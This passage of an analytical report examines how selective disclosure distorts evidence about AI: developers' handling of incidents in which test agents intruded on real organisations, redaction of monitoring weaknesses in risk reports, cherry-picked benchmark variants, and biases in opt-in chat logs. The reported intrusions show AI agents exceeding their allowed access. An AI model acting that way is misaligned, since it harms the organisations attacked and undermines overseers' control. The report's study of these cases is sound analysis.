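| 3 | Publishes | Silent | Publishes |
| 4 | Publishes | Silent | Silent |
| 5 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| **Rate that buyers assume for a silent developer** | **5** | **4** | **3.4** |

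Dye's problem is acute for AI developers. Anthropic said nothing about its models' intrusions before July 2026 because it hadn't found them. An outsider couldn't have told its silence from that of a developer with a clean record or one hiding a serious breach.

Buyers may also assume that a developer with no published incidents has had none, in which case even the best developer loses by publishing. Anyone who ranks companies by their number of database entries makes the same assumption and rewards those that disclose least.

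### What a developer gains and loses

Liability is one risk of disclosure. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want this information. US securities law can make silence safer than a partial account. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, investors can't bring a private claim for a pure omission under one anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can enforce its disclosure requirements. But some courts allow claims against a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened.

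Publishing a failure also invites questions about what the company left out, and a company can avoid them by staying silent. After Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions, US Representative Greg Casar sent the company a list of questions. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone noticed unusual activity before July 23. The office also asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs, and pointed out that OpenAI had by then published a full technical report on its own incident.

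The government's reaction may discourage other companies too. After the US restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models in June, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with officials, because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired (Fortune, 2026). The disclosures from July onwards count somewhat against his prediction.

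Reputational damage depends partly on whether competitors also disclose, because a developer that discloses alone appears to be the only one with a problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) reported that Anthropic's July disclosure came just over a week after OpenAI's. Disclosing second probably damages a developer's reputation less than disclosing first, which gives every developer a reason to wait.

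Finding failures takes substantial resources in itself. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the fourth intrusion in transcripts it came across while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

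Few smaller developers have the resources for a search on this scale, and a developer that doesn't search has no findings to disclose. Announcing the search also made it harder for Anthropic to plead ignorance. Outsiders know it has looked, so they can infer more from what it does and doesn't report about those transcripts.

But a company can also earn credit for candour. Shortly before its planned share offering, Anthropic published a long report on misuse of Claude, saying, according to WDBO, that it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". Misuse is among the easier things to admit, because the wrongdoers are spyware vendors and propagandists and the company appears as the one that caught them. Publishing such cases is therefore weak evidence that a company would publish its own mistakes.

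Anthropic has also disclosed some of its own failures. Its August 2026 risk report covers the dangers of its own models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on it by the blogger thezvi, discusses a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and an instance of agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring or restrictions. These admissions are embarrassing, which makes them harder to explain as advertising.

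Disclosure also helps other developers avoid the same failure. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error that gave its models access to the open internet. Any developer can check its own tests for that error, and one that uses the same outside test-builder as Anthropic has particular reason to. But most of this benefit goes to competitors, while the harms of disclosure fall on the company that discloses. Companies will therefore tend to share less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

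Fear that somebody else will publish first may be a stronger motive for disclosure, because a company that expects a failure to become public anyway can only choose whether to report it itself.

### How the failures of 2026 came to light

Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is good evidence of voluntary candour. Only its own records tied a model to the applications, or to the homicide tip that the Philadelphia police received, so it could probably have kept quiet about both. But it had reasons to be careful by then, because it was preparing to sell shares, answering questions from Congress and working with METR. According to Hoefer, the police still criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the tip.

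OpenAI was slower to tell the organisation affected when one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Trying to get the facts right can delay a report as much as trying to hide them, and anyone counting reports during that month would have missed this case whatever the reason for the delay.

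Google disclosed a failure under pressure after its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Because an outside lab had run the test, Google did not have sole control of the information. If the test had taken place entirely inside Google, the newspaper might never have learned about the hacks.

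In July 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sells no models, so it had no customers to lose by disclosing the incident. But the failure occurred in its own test, and it needs developers to keep giving it access to their models. It still disclosed the incident within weeks, on August 4, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar.

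These four organisations build or test the most advanced models, and they have transcripts to search and outsiders watching them. None is a hospital, bank or small software company using someone else's agent. Such organisations are less able to detect a failure and have fewer people asking about it, which fits the low disclosure rate that *Whose Risks Count?* found among companies that only deploy AI. The published cases are therefore much better evidence about failures in testing at a few large laboratories than about failures in everyday use.

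The timing of disclosures can mislead as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all published within about two weeks in July and August. A chart by publication date would show a sudden rise in failures, although one of Anthropic's intrusions dated from January. Each disclosure makes the next one easier and prompts other organisations to search for failures of their own, so reports arrive in clusters even when the failures were spread out over time.

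### What redaction leaves out

Organisations that disclose a failure still choose how much to reveal about it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* observes that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Investigators often need such material to learn why an agent failed.

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company published with what it held back. METR could do so for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has a public version and a longer internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that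 Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That is direct evidence that redaction can cause selection bias. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic may not have intended this. Details of how monitoring fails could help people or models evade it, so a company that withholds them only for security reasons will still make its monitoring look better than it is.

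Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the publication process. Outside reviews that a company can veto are still open to selection bias, because readers may never hear about the ones it blocks.

Anthropic more heavily redacted a second METR project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusions, which appear in its *Review of the "Risks from automated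 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the wording of the risk report differed between versions too. The public version acknowledges a significant speed-up in research but puts it below a factor of 2. Internally, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording is defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it leaves out the uncertainty, so it gives readers a firmer answer about whether the factor had reached 2 than Anthropic itself had.

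Redaction doesn't always matter this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR exercise on the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

Such statements address the problem that Dye identified. For its assessment of research speed, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers then know that the company chose to withhold evidence, which they can't know about a developer that says nothing. They still can't tell which conclusion that evidence supports. According to METR, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure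 how to interpret it.

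## What happens to benchmark results when developers choose which to publish?

Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI models, can mislead even when every published number is accurate. If a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will usually overstate how good that variant is, because it probably came first partly by luck.

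### Why the best of several scores is too high

Every test score contains some chance error, because different questions or judges would have given a slightly different result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants whose errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the variants' true level. With 27 variants, it will be about 2.0 above.

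Variants of the same model rarely have independent scores, because they share most of their training and tend to fail the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together, so it adds no differences for the developer to select on. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of *r*, the expected gain from publishing only the highest score is √(1 − *r*) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

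| Variants tested | Expected gain if independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.71 |

*Gains are in standard deviations of a single score.*

The same arithmetic makes failure rates look too low. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts in the long run, and its developer runs a 400-prompt test ten times with new prompts each time. The lowest of the ten results will typically be a little over 3%.

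### The 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. The scores measure user preference, not safety, but a developer could choose which safety results to publish in the same way.

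In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several variants under codenames and publish only the score of the one they released. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify who owned the codenamed models, they collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. Meta had 27 variants in testing shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers.

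Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain by choosing which results to publish. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The two figures can't both be right, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. Their appendix supports the smaller figure.

They also ran a live experiment, submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so chance could easily produce the gap between the identical copies, but a company that can discard the lower score still gets the higher rank.

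Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and they disclose this interest. They began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear in fewer battles than competitors' models. They published the codenames so that companies could correct any mistakes.

The ranking also had survivorship bias. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Between 9 and 47 models must be in both groups, so the site had effectively removed between 158 and 196 without listing them.

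A removed model keeps a score based on the prompts used before its removal. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. A strong multilingual model removed early would have been scored mostly on English prompts and would have missed later votes that might have raised its score. The removals affected 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones, so the distortion probably hurt open models somewhat more.

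### Luck or a better model?

The site's operators, now called Arena, disputed much of this. They said their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. They also calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new users vote.

The two sides are closer than they seem on how much luck contributes. The appendix by Singh and colleagues gives the standard error of an Arena score as about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. Multiplying 6.3 by the 2.25 in the table gives a gain from luck of about 14 points for the best of 50 identical variants, not far from Arena's figure of 11.

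They disagree more about variants that really differ in quality. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combines lucky scores with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, one of the values Singh and colleagues consider, the highest-scoring of 50 would score about 47 points above the average variant after 3,000 votes. About 43 of those points would reflect a better model, and only about four would be luck.

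Arena's argument works well for a customer who gets the exact variant that won, once enough new votes have come in, but it is weaker for comparisons between companies. If one company enters the best of 27 variants and another enters the only one it made, the first can rank higher even if its models are worse on average.

The top-scoring model may also be good only at winning votes. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version of Llama 4 was a different model from the one users had voted for.

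Private testing also gives companies conversations to train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. With none, the model beat a competitor on 23.5% of the questions in ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. If there is any gain there, new votes won't remove it, because the model really has become better at Arena's prompts.

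Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, states that a privately tested model's score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Developers must now confirm in writing that any model users can try on Arena before its official release is the same model they will release.

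Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test multiple variants privately, see the results and withdraw a variant during testing. The rules don't define "enough" new votes, whereas Arena's original plan specified 2,000. Readers also don't learn how many variants a company tried. According to its *FAQ*, Arena supports itself partly by selling evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in keeping private testing attractive to them.

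### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Outsiders can't apply the right correction without knowing how many variants a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants a company could have tried before its published lead over a competitor stopped being convincing.

In their statistical model, each score has three random parts. The first is the difficulty of the questions, which affects every model on the leaderboard and so cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The second is shared by all variants from the same company. The third is specific to each variant, so it is the only part the company can select on when it chooses which variant to publish.

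Yang and Chen then assume that none of the company's *k* variants is truly better than the competitor. A false lead is most likely when all of them are exactly as good as the competitor, so they calculate the probability for that case:

*Pr(M > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − r))ᵏ]*

Here *M* is the best variant's lead, *m* is a given size of lead, and *r* is the correlation between the variants' scores. *G* is the luck shared by all the variants' leads, including the competitor's luck. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ((m − G)/√(1 − r)) is the chance that one variant's lead is at most *m* for a given *G*. Raising this to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* leads are at most *m*, and subtracting the result from one gives the chance that at least one exceeds *m*. The formula averages that chance over the possible values of *G*.

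A published lead counts as supported if this probability is at most 5%. With a single variant, the lead must be at least 1.64 times its standard error. With 27 variants, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.7 times the standard error if the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.56 with each other and 0.5 with the competitor's.

For each lead, Yang and Chen plot the largest number of variants that keeps the probability at or below 5% against the assumed correlation. If the curve shows 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead would survive selection among up to 17 variants, provided every pair had at least that correlation. It would not survive selection among 27 variants correlated at 0.56. The curve rises with correlation because choosing the best variant gains less when the variants are nearly identical.

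They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming the company had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what was needed. Hidden selection was irrelevant for most neighbouring models because the published scores couldn't separate them anyway. Models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly.

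The lead for first place was 2.61 standard errors, and whether that claim holds could depend on selection. If the company had tried 27 variants, the claim would hold only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69. This threshold rises to 0.85 once the calculation accounts for selection in the winner's other statistics too. On the leaderboard's second version, one lead of 3.01 standard errors held after every adjustment at the assumed correlation of 0.56.

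The correlation is hard to guess. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, it was 0.90 across all questions but 0.46 for the score that would determine the ranking. That score weights each benchmark equally, so a mathematics test with 1,319 questions contributed far more chance error than MMLU, which has 14,042. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects as the random sample instead of its individual questions, the correlation for the ranking score rose to 0.92.

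The method can't reveal how many variants a company tried, or whether it tried more than one. Yang and Chen took the number 27 from Chatbot Arena and have no evidence that anyone did the same on the leaderboard they audited. Their guarantee also fails if a company uses its benchmark results to build new variants, which is a normal way to develop a model.

### Safety results in system cards and model cards

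Developers publish many safety results in model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and risks. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Developers choose which tests and results to include, and also which version of the model to test.

Choosing which tests to publish can create an apparent improvement even if the developer tries only one variant. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent safety tests on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. If it publishes the five results that improved most, their average improvement will be about 1.2 standard deviations.

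*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had safety-specific content. Keywords about information security appeared for 288 models, those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and those about harmful bias for 183.

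These counts overstate how many cards contain safety results, because a keyword search also finds general warnings. Chae and colleagues note that safety sections often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test or the failures it found. A model's popularity barely predicted how much its card covered. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

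Developers' reports say almost nothing about some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting on environmental impact, privacy and labour scored close to zero. One interviewee from a company described a reluctance to highlight risks. Others blamed a lack of meaningful tests or of staff to run them, so a missing result doesn't prove that the developer is hiding something.

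Even a test that appears in a card may give an incomplete picture. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, criticises developers that give results only for models with safeguards applied. Such a model may refuse to explain how to make a toxin even though it could do so without the safeguards. If a user gets around them, the published score will have understated the danger, so readers need results both with and without safeguards.

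In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much detail accompanies published scores. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the cases they checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they compared the developer's report with an outside tester's. On average, developers gave none of the basic settings and outside testers gave 16.6%.

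The developer was the only source of results in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents, so safety scores don't always depend more heavily on the developer's word. But these figures cover only published results. If a developer runs a safety test and doesn't publish the result, and no outsider runs the same test, the case isn't in the data.

There is also less evidence about how developers select safety results than about how they select capability results. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because they appeared on a public website, but a developer that tests ten variants for harmful answers on its own computers leaves no public trace. None of these studies gives even a rough figure, like the 27 for Meta's variants, for how many private runs precede a published safety score.

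### Making selection harder

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Readers would then see the losing scores, and statisticians could correct for the number of attempts. Arena already refuses to stop a test of a public model once it has begun, so banning withdrawals would extend that rule to unreleased models. The ban would not cover variants that a company had already tested and rejected on its own computers.

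A developer can remove the luck from its best variant's score without disclosing how the other variants did. It chooses the variant on one set of questions, then reports that variant's score on a new set that played no part in the choice. Arena's "preliminary" label works roughly this way. This method can't correct a report that leaves out whole tests, because those tests have no published result to check.

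Registering evaluations in advance makes missing tests easier to spot. Before seeing any results, the developer publicly records the model version, the safeguards, the tests and how many times it will run them. If the record lists 20 tests and the system card contains 12, anyone can ask about the other eight. Developers should still report failures they discover in unplanned tests, and label those tests as unplanned, since these failures can be the most important findings.

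Reuel and colleagues cite a proposed registration protocol, PREP-Eval, but registration seems to be rare. The field for a registration link in their database is empty for all 635 benchmarks, although some registrations may exist without a link that their software could find. A developer could also get around registration by running the tests privately and then registering only those that its model passes. Yang and Chen similarly argue that declaring the number of variants isn't enough without a record showing that the company fixed the list before it saw any benchmark results. Registration is therefore much stronger if an outside body keeps the test questions secret until the developer has registered.

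Publishing every run would give readers the most information, but full transcripts of biological tests could help someone cause harm and would expose the questions to future models. A complete list of tests and variants, with the number of runs and the score from each, would carry much less risk and would be enough to detect most of the selection that this kind of arithmetic can correct.

Third-party testing takes some of these choices away from the developer. It can also reveal disagreements between results. Reuel and colleagues compared 181 groups of results that each came from more than one organisation, and found that in 52% of the groups the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. Different test settings could explain many of these gaps, but missing documentation makes it hard to tell.

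Outside testing is also selective. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that outside testers concentrate on prominent models, mostly from the United States and China, and can't fill some gaps unless developers disclose more. Favourable results are still more likely to reach the public if the developer chooses which version they test or can veto their report, as Anthropic could with METR's. The developer and the tester should therefore agree on the model version and commit to publication before either sees a result.

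## What do opt-in chat logs leave out?

Outside researchers rely mainly on opt-in logs for evidence of what people ask AI systems in ordinary use and how the systems respond. What a collection leaves out depends largely on whether users agreed to share each conversation before or after it took place.

### How conversations get into the main collections

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to anyone who first agreed to let them publish the conversations. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a consent form and then confirm their choice in a pop-up window. Between April 2023 and May 2024 this produced about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses, and later releases are larger.

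*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that visitors to the website hosting Chatbot Arena had with 25 models between April and August 2023. The site was free, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use. Most were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and some of the prompts probably came from scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts.

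Users in ShareChat chose to share their conversations after having them, by creating public links, which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all allow. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations by searching for these links in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. The dataset therefore includes only conversations that someone made a link to and the archive picked up. ChatGPT supplied 72% of the conversations and Claude less than 1%.

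| Collection | How a conversation got in | When the user agreed | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (first release) | Free model access in exchange for consent | Before | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Use of a public demo site | Before | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | A link that the user published | After | 2.9% |

*OpenAI's moderation tool produced all three percentages. The LMSYS figure rests on a sample of 1,000 conversations, too few to distinguish it from ShareChat's.*

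### What the timing of consent changes

When users agree to share their chats beforehand, the outcome of a conversation can't affect whether it is collected, so dangerous answers are included along with good ones. But asking for this agreement affects who uses the chatbot and what they ask. Someone with an embarrassing symptom or a client's secret has good reason to avoid a chatbot that publishes everything.

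Zhao and colleagues suspect their users were unusually technical, because the chatbots ran on Hugging Face. They also think anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, add that free access without a login may have drawn people with low incomes or from countries where ChatGPT is banned. About 16% of the conversations came from Russia and 10% from China.

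People who share a link to a chat afterwards probably weren't thinking of researchers while they chatted, but they know how the conversation went when they decide to share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 conversations fail, and that users share 5% of the successful ones and 1% of the failures. The collection then holds 45 successes and one failure, so the failure rate appears to be about 2% instead of 10%. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a conversation is missing depends on whether it failed.

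Shared chats could also overrepresent bad answers. Yan and colleagues expect people to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, but some people share a chatbot's answer because it is absurd. Using a language model as judge, Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT fully satisfied 83% of users' requests and Claude 88%. Both figures are too high if people mostly publish successes and too low if they mostly publish blunders, and we can't tell which from the shared links alone.

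The toxicity figures are just as hard to interpret. WildChat's rate is probably high because anonymity attracted people who wanted toxic content, and ShareChat's is probably low because people don't publish their worst conversations.

Users also choose which model to try, which can distort comparisons within a collection. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged an answer in 21.6% of conversations with the model Vicuna-33B, but in only 2.7% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. Most of this eightfold difference reflects what people asked for, since the tool also flagged users' own messages in 22.8% of the Vicuna-33B conversations and 3.2% of the Vicuna-13B ones.

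Curators filter the data further when they clean it. The latest WildChat release has about 4.7 million conversations in its restricted version and 3.2 million in its public one. The public version omits content that moderation tools flagged, as Kireyev (2026) explains in *RAW*. Anyone who used it to estimate how often chatbots produce harmful text would be missing most of that text.

Donating a whole chat history avoids some of these problems. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and share them. The donors didn't know when they wrote their chats that researchers would read them, and they gave the full record instead of picking conversations. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. The average was 1.7 in WildChat as a whole, and 2.6 among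 WildChat users who were about as active as the donors.

That gap may be due as much to the product as to consent, since ChatGPT saves old conversations and makes it easy to return to them. Either way, WildChat is a poor place to look for failures that develop slowly, because only 3.7% of conversations in its first release went beyond ten turns.

### WildChat compared with Copilot logs

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with logs that didn't depend on volunteers. Working at Microsoft, they randomly sampled conversations with Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to the company's search engine, from April to September 2024. One sample contained about 1,000 conversations from each day. The other contained every conversation that 11,905 users had in those six months. They chose about 250 users for each number of active days so that the sample would include enough heavy users to study.

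They then applied the same labels to WildChat conversations from before September 2024, treating each IP address as one user. The table shows some of the subjects that differed most.

| Share of conversations about | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
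| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

*Light users were active on 1 to 10 days, heavy users on 26 or more.*

WildChat users resembled Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For subject matter, the divergence was 0.28 between WildChat and light Copilot users and 0.19 between WildChat and heavy ones. For types of task, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. Even people who used WildChat only once or twice tended to ask for the same things as Copilot's most frequent users.

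Much of WildChat consists of repeated prompt templates rather than conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a prompt as a template if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. Templates made up 39% of the public release, mostly in large bursts after August 2024. One template, which told the model to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat, accounted for about 200,000 conversations. If a model handles a template like this badly, the same failure can appear in the data tens of thousands of times.

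A few enthusiasts can have a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of English conversations in the first release asked for fiction, but when they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Just 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Attempts to bypass a model's safeguards were concentrated too. Zhao and colleagues found one widely copied prompt for erotica 3,903 times, from only 211 users. An analyst has to decide whether to count conversations or people, because the results can differ by a factor of five.

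The comparison with Copilot doesn't isolate the effect of consent. People come to Copilot from a search engine, which probably explains some of the questions about travel and electronics. Microsoft had removed likely bots from the Copilot data, which covered only the English interface, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson left the templates in WildChat. Copilot's users aren't representative of all chatbot users either. But the gaps are too large to treat WildChat as typical, and a much smaller random sample could well describe ordinary use better.

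The main safety concern is that light users may experience more failures. On Copilot, heavy users completed their tasks more often than light users, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 7.5 for gathering information. If the same is true elsewhere, logs that come mostly from heavy users will make chatbots look more reliable than they are for everyone else. The evidence is weak, though. Two people who checked WildChat's completion labels agreed only 62% of the time, and the labelling model often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had said only "Hi".

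### Failures that users don't signal

A conversation can enter a collection without anyone recognising that it contains a failure. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it, such as a correction or a complaint. For example, a user might thank a chatbot for a source it invented.

The study started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat's first release. It excluded those in which the chatbot refused at once and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled a random sample of 100,000 of the remaining conversations and found failures in 62,557. Of these, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones, and 9% had both.

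The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations are. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no later chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is still high and is the better estimate of how often people stay silent when they could object.

The overall failure rate is more doubtful. In a separate set of 2,000 single-message conversations, the same procedure found failures in 41.7%. If that set was typical, an overall rate of 63% would require failures in about 98% of the longer conversations, which is hard to believe. Potts and Sudhof report that Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels, but both models worked from the same short summary of each conversation, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

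Newer models did much better on those 2,000 prompts, with failure rates below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this is weak evidence about users, because no user saw the new answers.

Removing adversarial and explicit conversations makes sense for a study of everyday tasks, but it is also a form of selection. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has got what they wanted and won't complain. The study therefore excludes the safety failures that users have least reason to complain about, and its percentages don't apply to those failures.

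Dissatisfied users may leave instead of complaining. Kireyev measured this for refusals by comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. Many refusals are correct, but after a mistaken one, the log often ends before the user has complained.

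A complete log still contains these silent failures, and a careful reader or a better model can find them later. Incident reports are much less likely to include them, because people seldom notice them. Data that depend on complaints will also over-represent subjects in which mistakes are obvious. Among the ten most common subjects in the study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users tend to be experts and can run the code to check it.

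### Who donates, and who can't

In a study of more than 900 German Facebook users by Keusch and colleagues, about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those managed to do so, according to *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026). That means roughly 27% of everyone asked donated, 20% were unwilling, and 53% agreed but did not donate.

Some of the 53% may have changed their minds, but many probably couldn't work out how to request, download and upload the files. A simpler tool would help them, but not people who refused because their messages were too private. Losing each group probably also biases the data differently, since people who can't export a file are likely to have weaker digital skills, while people who refuse may have more sensitive conversations.

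*How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Ernesto de León, whose Dutch project invited about 4,600 members of a representative panel to donate their data. Around 500 did. These donors had better digital skills than the panel as a whole, and were older, better educated and more trusting of science. The relationships between people's characteristics and their online habits were often similar in both groups, though some changed direction. Donated data may therefore be good enough to study which people use a service more, even if they produce wrong estimates of how common a behaviour is.

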